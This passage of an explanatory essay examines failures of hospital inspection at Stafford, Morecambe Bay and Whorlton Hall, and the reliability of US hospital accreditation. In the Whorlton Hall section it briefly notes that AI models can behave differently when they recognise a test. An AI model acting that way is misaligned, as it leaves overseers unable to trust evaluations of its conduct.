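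On 14 January 2008 a Commission official told the health authority that the Commission was considering an investigation. On 28 January Wood wrote to the trust demanding information about its death rates. She copied in the health authority but not Monitor, because she did not know that the trust had applied for foundation status. Monitor approved the trust with effect from 1 February, and the Commission did not tell Monitor of its interest in the trust until 5 February.

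The health authority and the Commission already had information about both the application and the possible investigation. The health authority did not alert Monitor, and the Commission's regional office, which knew of the application, had not told head office. A 2005 agreement was supposed to prevent this by requiring the Commission's investigators to warn Monitor about any request to investigate a foundation trust, or a trust "known to be applying" for that status. But nobody was responsible for making sure that the investigators knew which trusts were applying. Anna Walker, the Commission's chief executive, learned about the application in March, when the trust came up in a conversation with a Monitor director about something else.

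William Moyes, then Monitor's chairman, testified that he would have put the application on hold if he had seen the letter of 28 January. There is little reason to doubt him, as Monitor had deferred the application once before. A single phone call would probably have stopped the approval, although it would not have added nurses to the wards.

### How the Commission found the failure

While its assessors were reading cleaning schedules, another part of the Commission had started screening hospitals for unusually high death rates after particular operations or illnesses. Some alerts came from its own analysts and others from the Dr Foster Unit, a research group at Imperial College London. The programme's first alert was about Stafford. In July 2007 the unit reported 11 deaths after operations on part of the small intestine, when it expected about five. The chief executive replied that the patients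 had been older and at higher risk, and promised a full report. The Commission reminded him twice but never received it. The trust did not answer the next letter, about patients with damaged arteries.

As the alerts built up, the Commission met on 11 January 2008 to discuss the trust. Staff looked at the death rates alongside the surveys, past ratings, a poor result in a review of how the trust managed medicines, and the critical inspection of 2002, apparently the first time anyone there had considered all of this together. Local people were also complaining. Julie Bailey, whose mother had died in the hospital, led a campaign group called Cure the NHS, and 30 to 40 patients and relatives had contacted the Commission by late February. It then made an unannounced visit, during which inspectors had to stop a patient from falling out of bed.

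The Commission launched a full investigation in March. After the announcement, 103 patients and relatives contacted it, and 99 of them were critical or had had a bad experience. Investigators interviewed more than 300 people, read over 1,000 documents and examined the notes of 30 patients who had died. They inspected the emergency department in May, and what they found was so bad that they told the chief executive late that night. They considered ordering the department to close, but decided that leaving local people without one would be more dangerous.

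Ten months earlier, the same organisation had found the trust compliant on every standard it checked. The investigators succeeded because they started from what had happened to patients, went onto the wards, and required evidence for the trust's explanations. The Commission could not have done this everywhere, as it carried out only 17 such investigations in its lifetime, while the health check had to cover about 570 trusts every year. It considered some 85 alerts across the country of the kind that pointed it to Stafford, and almost all turned out to have an innocent explanation.

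The investigation was also slow. It began more than eight months after the first alert, and the Commission took another year to publish its findings, in March 2009. The Commission pressed the trust to fix the most urgent problems during the investigation. But the public inquiry found that other regulators waited for the findings instead of judging for themselves what patients needed, and that patients remained at risk in the meantime.

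### What the death rates could prove

A standardised mortality ratio is the number of deaths at a hospital divided by the number expected, times 100. Statisticians estimate the expected number from death rates at other hospitals among patients of the same age and sex with the same condition, so a ratio of 100 is average. The Healthcare Commission found that the ratio for adults admitted to the trust as emergencies ranged from 127 to 145 over the three years to March 2008. Dr Foster, which publishes comparisons of hospitals, had separately calculated a ratio of 127 for the whole hospital in 2005–06 and published it in its April 2007 guide. The two calculations covered different groups of patients, so the shared figure of 127 is a coincidence.

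The trust blamed its high mortality ratio on its records. Hospital clerks turn each patient's notes into codes for the main illness and any others, and a statistician sees only the codes. Suppose 1,000 patients have an average 10% risk of dying with normal care, so about 100 will die. If the clerks leave out many of the patients' other illnesses, the patients will look healthier than they are, and the statistician might expect only 80 deaths. With 100 deaths against 80 expected, the hospital's ratio is 125, although nobody has treated a patient badly.

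This suspicion was reasonable, and the trust's coding was poor. In January 2007 an outside firm found errors in about 20% of it. Later that year, staff checked the notes of 161 patients who had died and had to change the recorded diagnosis in 75 cases. The trust also blamed a lack of care for elderly people outside hospital, which the ratio also does not account for. If frail people have nowhere else to go, more of them will die in hospital, however good the hospital is.

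Statisticians can find something alarming at almost any hospital if they divide the data in enough ways, as Rashmi Shukla of the health authority warned her colleagues in January 2008. The Commission put the probability that Stafford's figures were due to chance at under 5%. But such a test measures how often an average hospital would have figures that bad by chance, and among a few hundred hospitals, several would.

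Still, luck is a poor explanation for a ratio that had been higher than expected every year since 2003, in patients with many different conditions. Coding errors were a possible explanation, but the trust did not show that its errors were large enough to account for the ratio, or that they mostly raised it. The Commission's analysts thought coding could not explain the deaths of patients with damaged arteries, and Shukla, despite her caution, did not think it fully explained the high rates at her region's hospitals. Settling the matter required reading the notes of patients who had died to see how staff had treated them. The trust read some, but the Commission judged its reviews not objective enough, and found poor care in the notes that the trust should have noticed.

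I think Francis was right to call the argument over the figures "arid". A high ratio is what Bevan and Hood call a "tin opener", a reason to investigate. The trust and the health authority spent much of their effort on whether the number was accurate, when they could have been checking whether patients were safe.

The ratio does not count avoidable deaths either. If a hospital with 1,000 expected deaths has 1,270, the number of avoidable deaths could be lower than 270, because some of the patients may have been sicker than their codes suggested and some of the excess may be due to chance. It could also be higher, because "expected" means average, and patients die of mistakes at average hospitals too. Doctors have to study a patient's case to judge whether the death was avoidable, and even then they may disagree. The Commission reviewed the notes of 30 patients, too few to estimate a total.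 It found at least one unsatisfactory element of care in many of the cases, but this does not show that those patients would otherwise have lived. The ratio also misses most of the suffering at Stafford, because it does not count harm to patients who survived, such as a night spent in wet sheets.

Later in 2009, a new Dr Foster guide ranked the trust ninth in England for safety. The trust had made some real improvements. It had gained 46 qualified nurses since January 2008, and early figures suggested that fewer emergency patients were dying. But in November 2008 it was still 40 nurses short of the number it had agreed it needed, and it is hard to believe that it became one of the ten safest in the country within a year. The Royal College of Surgeons had to review the surgical department again in 2009 because the trust had still not resolved the problems there.

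## Facts that never reached the inspector at Morecambe Bay and Whorlton Hall

At Stafford, regulators failed to share what they knew, but in two other scandals the people with the decisive facts worked inside the hospital. Managers at the Morecambe Bay trust did not show regulators a critical review of its maternity services until after the trust had gained foundation status. Staff at Whorlton Hall, a private hospital for people with learning disabilities and autistic people, abused patients out of sight of official visitors. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) passed both institutions, and in each case it did not publish an uncomfortable report of its own.

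### Deaths at Furness General Hospital

The Morecambe Bay trust runs Furness General Hospital in Barrow, an isolated town in north-west England. The fullest account of the hospital's maternity unit is *The Report of the Morecambe Bay Investigation* (Kirkup, 2015), which the government commissioned to cover 2004 to 2013. Kirkup's panel screened 233 pregnancies at the trust, including every stillbirth and every death of a mother or newborn, and chose 63 for a full clinical review. It found significant or major failures of care in 20 cases at Furness General, in which three mothers and 16 babies died. The panel judged that different care should have saved one of the mothers and 11 of the babies. Such judgments involve hindsight, but the panel also reviewed the trust's hospital in Lancaster and found such failures only about a quarter as often there.

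Midwives, obstetricians and paediatricians at Furness General barely cooperated with each other. Some midwives pursued normal birth "at any cost" and discouraged doctors from stepping in. When something went wrong, one senior midwife usually decided how to investigate it and often did so herself, although she also represented midwives in disputes with management. In October 2008 a consultant obstetrician wrote to the clinical director about a recent stillbirth. He compared it to a death in 2004 and warned of further tragedies, but got no reply.

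At Stafford, high death rates eventually led inspectors to the hospital. Maternity statistics did not reveal the danger at Morecambe Bay, because most births go well even when care is poor. A regulator could learn of it only from people who had seen it or documents that described it.

### The Fielding review

Five serious incidents occurred in the unit in 2008. In one, a baby called Joshua Titcombe died of an infection that staff had missed for almost 24 hours. His father, James, complained, and outside clinicians confirmed that Joshua's care had been at fault.

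Early in 2009 the trust applied for foundation status. Monitor required a list of recent serious incidents, and the trust listed 12, including the five from maternity. Monitor's staff asked the CQC about the five, learned that it had not known of them as a group, and put the application on hold.

Angela Brown, a senior nurse at the regional health authority, suspected that the separate investigations had missed a common cause. She suggested an outside review led by Dame Pauline Fielding, an experienced nurse and manager. The trust's chief executive, Tony Halsall, commissioned the review but told Fielding not to reinvestigate the incidents. He wanted her to look at how the service could improve.

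Fielding delivered a draft in March 2010. She found that "team working is dysfunctional in some parts of the maternity service", and she criticised the operating theatres and the way the unit checked its own care. But she wrote that the five incidents seemed "coincidental rather than evidence of serious dysfunction". Her team had seen only the trust's brief reports on the incidents, so it had little basis for this conclusion.

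The trust sent the draft back twice for small changes and had the final version in August. The health authority received a copy in late October, after Brown had asked more than once. The CQC, Monitor and the trust's own board did not get it until April 2011, about six months after Monitor granted the trust foundation status.

Halsall told Kirkup that he should have taken the report to the board, but he denied a cover-up. He thought it had "got lost" while regulators were asking for hundreds of other documents. The trust's chairman, however, said that the board and the executives had clearly wanted staff to act on the report. A later interim chairman found it in a filing cabinet. Kirkup concluded that there had probably been some conscious suppression, though he could not rule out other explanations. This seems fair. The trust was small and overstretched, but it was also slow to hand over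 the report when asked, and Monitor had made clear that the application would fail if the CQC had more than "minor concerns".

### Reassurance in a circle

The CQC had a chance to find the common cause itself. Its regional managers, who mostly came from social care, referred the incidents to its national investigations team in May 2009. An investigations manager rejected the referral within three working days, while Monitor was pressing for an answer. She had a list of the main causes of death and saw no pattern because the causes differed. She had not seen the trust's investigation reports and did not consult a maternity specialist. Kirkup's panel read the patients' notes and found that staff had repeatedly failed to monitor mothers and babies, to recognise when they were deteriorating, and to tell one another. The manager later told the panel she was sorry she had not taken the case.

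Over the following year, each of the four main overseers took comfort from the others.

| Body | What reassured it | What lay behind the reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Regional health authority | The trust's assurances, and later the CQC's decision to register the trust | The trust had looked at each incident separately |
| CQC | The health authority's view, and the health ombudsman's decision not to investigate Joshua's death | The ombudsman expected the CQC to deal with the wider problems |
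| Health ombudsman | The CQC's promise of close oversight | The CQC's concern was already fading |
| Monitor | The CQC's risk rating and the health authority's assurances | Monitor did not examine the evidence on the incidents itself |

Kirkup wrote that "assurance had become circular". Several reassurances about hygiene at Stafford had rested on one weak check, but some at Morecambe Bay rested on no check at all. The CQC's director of operations took the ombudsman's decision as a sign that the problems had been, or were being, resolved.

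From April 2010 every NHS trust had to register with the CQC, which attached conditions to 22 of 378 registrations. In December 2009 the CQC's regional director had told James Titcombe that the CQC was determined to use its registration powers to improve the Morecambe Bay trust. The director then retired, and by March his successor's team was reporting only minor concerns, about staffing. A national panel questioned this assessment, but the regional team did not change it, and the CQC registered the trust without conditions. It had the trust's action plans, but no direct evidence that anyone was carrying them out.

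The CQC lowered its risk rating for the trust to "green" on 12 April, and Monitor restarted the application. After the Stafford scandal, the Department of Health had added a quality-of-care check for new applicants. The trust avoided this check because Monitor had deferred its original application, not rejected it. Monitor granted foundation status around 1 October 2010.

Cynthia Bower, then the CQC's chief executive, later accepted that registering the trust without conditions had been a mistake, because it signalled to everyone else that all was well. Monitor said in its response to an internal audit of the affair that judging the quality of care was largely the CQC's task, and that it did not want to duplicate that work. This division of labour is sensible if the body responsible for judging care does so.

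### Whether more visits would have uncovered the problems

The CQC inspected the trust in June 2010, three months after Fielding's draft, and found it compliant. The inspectors were generalists following up a shortage of maternity staff, and a second visit of the same kind would probably also have found the trust compliant.

Specialists might have found the problems on a visit. In late 2011 Monitor commissioned a clinical review from a Manchester hospital trust, and the reviewers reported serious weaknesses. But they had the advantage of arriving after the alarm had been raised. In June a coroner had strongly criticised Joshua's care, the loss of an important chart and the way midwives had prepared their evidence together, and in September the police had opened an investigation. Even so, David Bennett, Monitor's chief executive, concluded that a regulator had to send in "real experts spending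 real time on the ground" where there were warning signs.

The CQC knew by January 2010 that Fielding's review existed. It could simply have asked for the document and withheld unconditional registration from the trust until it had read the findings. The most useful disclosure, the list of incidents, reached the regulators only because Monitor required it on its application form.

Getting hold of a document is not enough, however. The health authority had Fielding's report from October 2010, but none of its directors read it. In September 2011 its staff were still telling the Department of Health that Fielding had found the incidents to be coincidental. Halsall's instruction did as much damage as the delay, because it kept the most important question out of a report that people assumed had answered it.

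Kirkup recommended that NHS boards have a duty to report the findings of outside investigations openly and notify regulators promptly, and that every external review of a suspected service failure be registered with the CQC and Monitor. This has only partly happened. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS Trusts*, the CQC asks trusts for details of relevant outside reviews from the previous 12 months. A yearly request could easily come too late, since the Morecambe Bay trust won its approval within two months of receiving Fielding's final report. Patient Safety Learning's *Royal colleges should be more open on care reviews* reports that Kirkup was disappointed to learn that trusts had published few of the reviews they commissioned from medical royal colleges. The CQC had not known about some of them.

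### Abuse behind a "good" rating

Whorlton Hall had 17 beds and treated NHS patients. In 2019 an undercover reporter for the BBC programme *Panorama* filmed support workers there taunting, intimidating and restraining patients. The hospital closed soon afterwards. Prosecutors brought 27 charges against nine staff, and a jury convicted four of them in April 2023, according to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *Whorlton Hall trial concludes* (2023).

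The CQC had rated Whorlton Hall "good" in 2016. According to a BBC article archived by News Sniffer, officials from various agencies visited the hospital at least 100 times in the year before the abuse came to light, or about twice a week on average. Some may have come to see a single patient or to settle a contract, so these were not 100 inspections.

Whorlton Hall is a standard example of a closed culture, a setting whose staff, isolation and dependent residents make abuse likely and hard for outsiders to see. Each of an inspector's usual sources is weak in such a place. Visitors to a 17-bed hospital are conspicuous, and staff can behave well until they leave. The records are no more independent, because the people who restrain a patient also write down why it was necessary. Staff who speak up have to go on working with the colleagues they have accused. Residents may find it hard to describe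 what has happened to them, and after the interview they still depend on the same staff for meals and help with washing. (AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.)

When staff perform for visitors, making visits harder to prepare for is far more useful than making more of them. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that, as on the ward imagined earlier, things go wrong on one shift in twenty. If staff ignored visitors, inspectors who visited 100 randomly chosen shifts would have a 99% chance of seeing abuse at least once. If staff were instead on their best behaviour during 49 visits out of 50, each visit would have only a one in 1,000 chance of revealing abuse, and 100 visits would have about a 10% chance between them. Ten surprise visits at odd hours would do as well as those 100 if they caught staff off guard one time in five.

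The CQC asked Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist, whether it could have recognised the abuse at Whorlton Hall earlier. Her first report, published in March 2020 (CQC, 2020), gave several reasons why it had not. HSJ's *Unannounced CQC visits may have exposed Whorlton Hall quicker* reports her view that more unannounced visits could have exposed the failings sooner.

Murphy also proposed ways to learn what happens when no inspector is present. They included closed-circuit television and in-depth interviews with residents and families during and between inspections, according to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy*. Another was to interview short-term staff who had since left. This would cost little and looks especially promising, because temporary workers have seen ordinary shifts from the inside, as the BBC's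 reporter did, and have much less to fear from colleagues after leaving.

Cameras record every shift, but they also film people in what is effectively their home, and somebody has to watch the footage. If the hospital's owner controls the recordings, inspectors will again depend on what the owner chooses to show them. Murphy suggested only that such changes might have made it possible to detect the abuse.

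### Reports the CQC did not publish

In 2015, a CQC team led by Barry Stanley-Wilkinson inspected Whorlton Hall and drafted a report that rated it "requires improvement". The CQC did not publish the report. It inspected again in 2016 and published the "good" rating.

After the *Panorama* broadcast, the CQC at first defended this decision, and a parliamentary committee accused it of a "whitewash". The CQC then commissioned a review from David Noble. BBC News' *Whorlton Hall abuse* gives one of the main reasons Noble found for withholding the draft: CQC staff considered it "not of publishable quality" and short of evidence for some findings. Stanley-Wilkinson objected that a quality panel should have made that judgment, and that the draft never went to one.

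According to the CQC's own summary, Noble concluded that the CQC was wrong not to publish the report, both before the 2016 inspection and after an internal investigation into the matter. Managers do need to stop badly supported reports, since false alarms harm sound hospitals, but when evidence is missing they should look for it in the inspectors' notes or cut the claims it was meant to support. Noble also recommended making inspection notes more secure and easier to find, which suggests that checking them was not simple at the time.

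Whether publication would have protected anyone is less certain. Stanley-Wilkinson, who later resigned, called the failure to publish a missed opportunity to potentially prevent the abuse. The CQC's chief executive, Ian Trenholm, accepted Noble's conclusion but told Brentwood Live that the 2015 inspection had found problems with how the hospital operated and no evidence of abuse. He was right that a grade of "requires improvement" would not have exposed the abuse that cameras later recorded. But it would have given families and the NHS bodies paying for places a reason to ask questions, and given later inspectors a reason to doubt what they were shown.

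The CQC had already faced a similar dispute over Morecambe Bay. In 2011 one of its officials reviewed how it had regulated the trust, and the CQC did not publish the review. In September 2012 its new chief executive, David Behan, asked the accountants Grant Thornton to examine its handling of the trust. They reported in June 2013, and one of their main concerns was an "apparent decision in March 2012 to delete" the internal review, according to Public Finance's *CQC apologises for Morecambe Bay failures*. They thought the deliberate failure to provide such important information "could properly be characterised as a 'cover-up'", although they found no evidence of a systematic one. They also found that the CQC's former leaders had concealed from Monitor how badly the CQC had failed, according to HSJ's *Grant Thornton report reveals 'delicate' CQC and Monitor debate*.

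The CQC's former deputy chief executive, who had attended the meeting, denied that anyone there had decided to delete the review. *Morecambe Bay cover-up*, an article on politics.co.uk, quotes Grant Thornton as saying that she "did not unequivocally deny" giving such an instruction. Her explanation, in a BBC interview reported by National Health Executive, was that the review had called the CQC's work satisfactory when it plainly was not. If so, the review was too favourable to the CQC, which would be a good reason to correct it rather than withhold it from the public.

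The CQC (2013) published Grant Thornton's report in full, apologised, and admitted having given "false assurances to the public and to Monitor". It blamed a failure of leadership and a defensive culture. The dispute over the internal review does not show that anyone had hidden bad news when the CQC registered the trust in 2010. One of the CQC's non-executive directors suspected a wish to avoid another Stafford, but Kirkup looked hard for signs of this and found little. He attributed the decision to register the trust to incompetence and a desire to believe that the trust was improving.

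A fixed deadline for publishing every inspection report, with disputed findings marked, would have been more useful than more visits. So would a rule that someone other than the managers responsible for regulating a hospital must approve any decision to withhold its report. More visits would not have made managers release reports they were unwilling to publish. At Whorlton Hall, a further visit made matters worse because it gave the CQC a favourable report to publish in place of the critical one.

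## American hospital accreditation, where the hospital pays the inspector

England's hospital inspectors worked for public bodies, and a hospital could not choose a different one. In the United States, most hospitals choose and pay a private inspector. The federal government has tested these inspectors by sending a second team to some of the same hospitals, and the second team has often found serious problems that the first did not report.

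### How a hospital qualifies for Medicare

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. To receive its payments, a hospital must meet health and safety standards called the Medicare conditions, which cover areas such as infection control, patients' rights and fire safety. To show that it meets them, a hospital can either be inspected by a state agency acting for the federal government, or be inspected and accredited by a private organisation that the government has approved. Medicare "deems" an accredited hospital to have met the conditions, and state inspectors stop making routine visits. Americans call either kind of inspection a survey.

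The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, oversees the accreditors. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), 82% of hospitals in Medicare, not counting psychiatric and small rural hospitals, qualified through accreditation in the year to September 2021. Of the four competing accreditors, the Joint Commission had 2,922 hospitals and the other three had 587 between them. Accreditation lasts up to three years, and the accreditor must return unannounced before it expires. Its surveyors watch staff treat patients, read medical records, and check the building and the staff's qualifications.

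When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it wrote the Joint Commission's role into law, so for decades the Commission's hospital programme did not need approval from the agency that runs Medicare. *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), argued for changing this. Congress removed the special status in 2008, and since July 2010 the Joint Commission has had to apply for approval like its competitors.

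Accreditation has also spread because state agencies are busy. They give low priority to the first survey of any new facility that could use an accreditor instead, so paying for a private survey often gets a facility into Medicare sooner.

### Who the accreditor works for

An accreditor that denies accreditation to many of its customers risks losing them to a competitor or to the state. In the year to September 2021, the four accreditors carried out 1,186 hospital surveys and reported 21 denials. The Joint Commission carried out 913 of the surveys and reported four of the denials. DNV, the next largest, reported 13 denials from 167 surveys. This difference does not prove that the Joint Commission was lenient, because a larger share of DNV's surveys were first surveys, in which any serious deficiency means denial until the hospital fixes it. But CMS found that accreditors sometimes graded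 a problem as minor when their own surveyors' notes described something more serious, which would make denials rarer than they should be.

Some accreditors also sell advice. A hospital can pay for a mock survey, with a written report on what it needs to fix, from the organisation that will later judge it. (AI developers that hire their own auditors create a similar conflict.)

In September 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* published Stephanie Armour's "Watchdog Awards Hospitals Seal of Approval Even After Problems Emerge", an investigation of hospitals that had kept their accreditation despite serious violations. The article questioned how well accreditors carried out surveys and how open they were about them, and it pointed to the conflict between accrediting hospitals and advising them, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026).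 CMS opened its own investigation in response. Like the English scandals, these cases cannot show how often inspectors miss violations, but they were not the only examples. When CMS proposed new rules in 2024, one of its concerns was that some facilities had kept their accreditation even after Medicare had expelled them, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *CMS issues final rule to enhance AO oversight*.

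In December 2018, CMS asked for public comments on accreditors' consulting businesses. It worried that an accreditor could recommend a hospital to Medicare while its consulting arm was being paid to help the same hospital pass. Some accreditors answered that internal firewalls kept the two businesses apart, but CMS thought these might not be enough. CMS accepted that advice helps hospitals improve. But many consultants who aren't accreditors sell the same advice, so hospitals would lose little if accreditors stopped selling it to the hospitals they accredit.

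A conflict of interest gives inspectors a reason to be lenient, but showing that they are lenient because of it requires other evidence. A field experiment in India, described later, tested this by changing who paid the auditor. The American government instead compared the findings of two sets of inspectors.

### A second inspection within 60 days

Congress has required checks on the Joint Commission's hospital surveys since 1972. Until the pandemic, CMS mostly checked them with "validation surveys", in which a state team fully inspected a hospital within 60 days after the accreditor did. The state team did not know what the accreditor had found.

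CMS then compared the accreditor's findings with the state team's "condition-level" deficiencies, which are failings that substantially limit a hospital's ability to give adequate care or that threaten patients' health and safety. If the accreditor had reported nothing comparable to one of these deficiencies, even as a minor problem, CMS counted a miss. A single miss was enough for CMS to classify the accreditor's whole survey as disparate. The disparity rate is the number of disparate surveys divided by the number of validation surveys.

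The latest published rates for hospitals are several years old, because CMS suspended validation surveys on 4 March 2020.

| | Year to September 2019 | October 2019 to 4 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the validation sample | 99 | 40 |
| Hospitals where the state team found a serious deficiency | 48 | 19 |
| Of these, hospitals where the accreditor missed at least one | 42 | 18 |
| Disparity rate | 42% | 45% |
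| Share of hospitals with a serious deficiency where the accreditor missed at least one | 88% | 95% |

The 2019 disparity rate is 42 divided by 99, or 42%. At 51 of the other 57 hospitals, the state team found nothing serious, so there was nothing for the accreditor to miss. The state team found serious deficiencies at 48 hospitals, and the accreditor had reported a match for every serious deficiency at only six of them. The last row of the table, which divides the third row by the second, is therefore more informative than the official rate.

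With only 99 hospitals in the sample, chance alone could easily move the disparity rate by ten percentage points either way, so the rise from 42% to 45% means nothing. The high level of the rate matters more, and CMS considers that rates have been above an acceptable level for most types of facility since 2000. The problem was not limited to the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, whose rate for hospitals was 42% in 2019. DNV's was 43% that year, although it was based on only seven surveys.

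Much of the disagreement was about buildings. Over the two periods, 48 of the 67 hospitals with serious deficiencies had them in the physical environment, and most of these deficiencies concerned fire safety, such as sprinklers and smoke barriers. Fire safety matters, but these deficiencies are a different kind of problem from the harm patients suffered at Stafford.

The accreditors also missed serious deficiencies that had nothing to do with the building. In 2019, state teams cited hospitals 17 times for serious failures of infection control, and the accreditors had missed 11 of these. They had also missed 10 of the 16 on patients' rights. State teams found at least one such deficiency at 31 hospitals, and the accreditor had missed at least one at 30 of them.

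### The accreditors' replies

The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* warns that the disparity rate reflects more than an accreditor's performance, and that a high rate does not necessarily mean the accreditor's work was unsatisfactory. CMS makes the same points in its reports to Congress. These points are worth taking seriously for several reasons.

The two teams visited up to 60 days apart, and the comparison assumes that whatever the state team found was already there when the accreditor came. That is much more likely to be true of a missing fire barrier than of a nurse who skips washing her hands or a ward that is short of staff that week. The difference in timing is therefore a weaker objection to the findings on fire safety, where accreditors missed a great deal, than to those on patient care.

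The teams also used different methods. State inspectors checked hospitals directly against Medicare's conditions, while accreditors could write their own standards and design their own surveys if CMS judged them at least as demanding. This difference could explain some of the mismatches, but a hospital with a serious infection control failure should fail under either set of standards.

The disparity rate also counts a hospital against the accreditor if the accreditor missed even one serious deficiency there, regardless of what else it reported. State teams found serious deficiencies at all five psychiatric hospitals in the 2020 sample. The Joint Commission had reported some matching problems at each hospital but missed at least one serious deficiency at each, so its disparity rate for these hospitals was 100%.

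An invented example shows how much this rule can matter. Suppose a hospital has three serious deficiencies, and the state team and the accreditor's team each have a 60% chance of spotting any one of them, independently of the others. The state team will find at least one about 94% of the time. When it does, there is a 60% chance that the accreditor has missed at least one of those the state team found, so an accreditor as good as the state's inspectors would look bad.

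The rate also counts only the accreditor's misses. If the accreditor finds a serious problem that the state team overlooks, the rate does not change. The state inspectors' findings are a second opinion about a hospital and may themselves be wrong or incomplete.

These objections are a better defense of the accreditors than of the value of accreditation. In the example, two equally good teams disagreed at 60% of the hospitals with findings, and the real figure in 2019 was 88%. If equally skilled teams disagreed that often over three deficiencies, each would have to be missing most of them. So either the accreditors were worse at finding serious problems than the state inspectors, or neither was good at it, or many problems came and went within weeks. In all three cases, a patient who relies on a clean report has reason to worry.

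### Whether accredited hospitals have better results

Accreditation could still be worth having if patients do better at accredited hospitals. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five found none, and no study concluded that accreditation did harm overall. Studies linked accreditation with lower death rates only for the American and Danish schemes, and some of those studies compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards to hospitals that complied poorly. That comparison cannot separate the effect of accreditation from the effect of good management, because well-run hospitals tend to both comply with standards and keep their patients alive.

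In a 2018 *BMJ* study, Lam and colleagues compared accredited American hospitals with those surveyed by state agencies and found little difference in death rates. The study does not measure what inspection achieves, because both groups are inspected and they differ in other ways. But it gives patients little reason to prefer one kind of inspector over the other.

The choice of accreditor does not seem to matter much either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared hospitals accredited by DNV with those accredited by the Joint Commission on 24 measures. They differed significantly only on deaths from heart failure, where the Joint Commission's hospitals did better. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 such tests.

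### Fewer deaths while inspectors are in the building

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at U.S. hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during the week of a Joint Commission survey with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. It covered 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Because the surveys are unannounced, patients who fall ill in a survey week should be much like those who fall ill in the surrounding weeks.

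In survey weeks, 7.03% of 244,787 admissions ended in death within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of 1,462,339 in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%, an adjusted difference of 0.38 points, or about one fewer death per 260 admissions. When the survey dates were reshuffled at random 1,000 times, the real fall was larger than 99.5% of the changes found with the reshuffled dates.

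If the inspectors' presence caused the fall in deaths, hospitals are slightly more dangerous than they need to be in ordinary weeks, and they can improve almost at once without new equipment. Fox News' *When hospital inspectors are in town, fewer patients die, study says* reports an extrapolation of 3,600 fewer deaths a year if major teaching hospitals kept up their survey-week performance. That is probably optimistic, because the improvement disappeared soon after the inspectors left and staff may not be able to stay that alert all year.

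The result also means that inspectors see a hospital performing slightly better than usual. The effect is too small to explain how an inspector could miss a disastrous hospital, since a death rate that is far too high would remain so during the visit. But it is an average over nearly 2,000 hospitals, and staff at a few of them may have changed their behaviour much more, as staff at Whorlton Hall presumably did for visitors.

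It is less clear why fewer patients died. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals, or in their other measures of safety, which should have improved if hospitals had simply followed the inspectors' standards more closely. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* reports their suggestion that staff became more vigilant in general, much as drivers slow down when they see a police car. Jena, a co-author, had thought it entirely possible that more patients would die, because a survey is an "enormous fire drill" that could distract staff from patients.

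Managers might also have brought in more experienced staff for the week of the inspection, which would help patients even if no one became more vigilant. Arora, a commentator quoted in The Rheumatologist, wondered whether hospitals were making a concerted effort to follow safe practices or there was "something else going on".

Patients in survey weeks were apparently a little healthier to begin with, since adjustment cut the gap in deaths from 0.18 points to 0.12. Differences that the records did not capture could explain some of the remaining gap. However, admissions did not change significantly, so there is no sign that hospitals turned away many difficult cases. Chance is another possible explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points and nearly includes zero. The reshuffling test makes chance alone unlikely, though.

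*CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization Standards* (Slater, 2026) reports that CMS has cited instances in which accreditors gave hospitals advance notice of surveys. If some hospitals in the study knew a visit was coming and improved their care beforehand, the weeks before the survey would look better than usual, and the comparison would understate the survey's effect.

### Medicare's new rules for accreditors

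CMS proposed tighter rules in February 2024. They would have barred accreditors from selling advice to a facility before its first survey, in the 12 months before a repeat survey, or in response to a complaint. They would also have barred anyone at an accreditor with a recent interest in a hospital from taking part in its survey. Accreditors would have had five business days to withdraw a facility's accreditation after CMS notified them that it had expelled the facility from Medicare.

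The agency issued the final rule in June 2026, and it takes effect on 16 June 2027. The rule limits the advice accreditors can sell to the facilities they accredit (CMS, 2026). It also bars accreditors' owners and employees from taking part in surveys of hospitals in which they or their close relatives have an interest. Accreditors that perform unacceptably will have to publish a plan to correct their performance. Accreditors must also match their basic standards to Medicare's conditions, which should remove one excuse for disagreeing with government inspectors. Hospitals will still choose their accreditor and pay its fees.

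The rule also ends the 60-day validation survey. Instead, government observers will accompany the accreditor's team and grade its work. CMS tried this in 30 surveys in 2019, paused to improve the method, and resumed in the 2024 financial year. The American Hospital Association describes the change as a way to reduce the burden on hospitals, which no longer have to undergo two full inspections within two months. According to The Joint Commission, CMS sends one observer for each Joint Commission surveyor and expects to do fewer of these checks than it did validation surveys. The observers do not inspect the hospital separately or issue a report on it.

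Observing the accreditor's survey answers the complaint about timing, because everyone sees the same hospital on the same days. It also shows how a surveyor works, including which questions she asks and which rooms she skips. But the old check was valuable because the second team didn't know what the first had found and decided for itself where to look. An observer mostly sees what the surveyor chooses to look at. The surveyor also knows she is being graded, and Barnett and colleagues give some reason to expect people to work better than usual when they know that. CMS could have met much of the timing objection by sending the second team within a few days of the first, which would have kept an independent check on the surveys that nobody observes.

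## The Care Quality Commission's risk scores and ratings since 2013

England's Care Quality Commission (CQC) had about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 care providers, so it first had to decide where to send them. After the Stafford inquiry reported in 2013, it introduced a new statistical score to help choose which hospitals to inspect, and much larger teams to inspect and rate them. Researchers have since tested whether the score identified the right hospitals, whether inspectors agree with each other, and whether patients were safer afterwards.

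### How a risk score works

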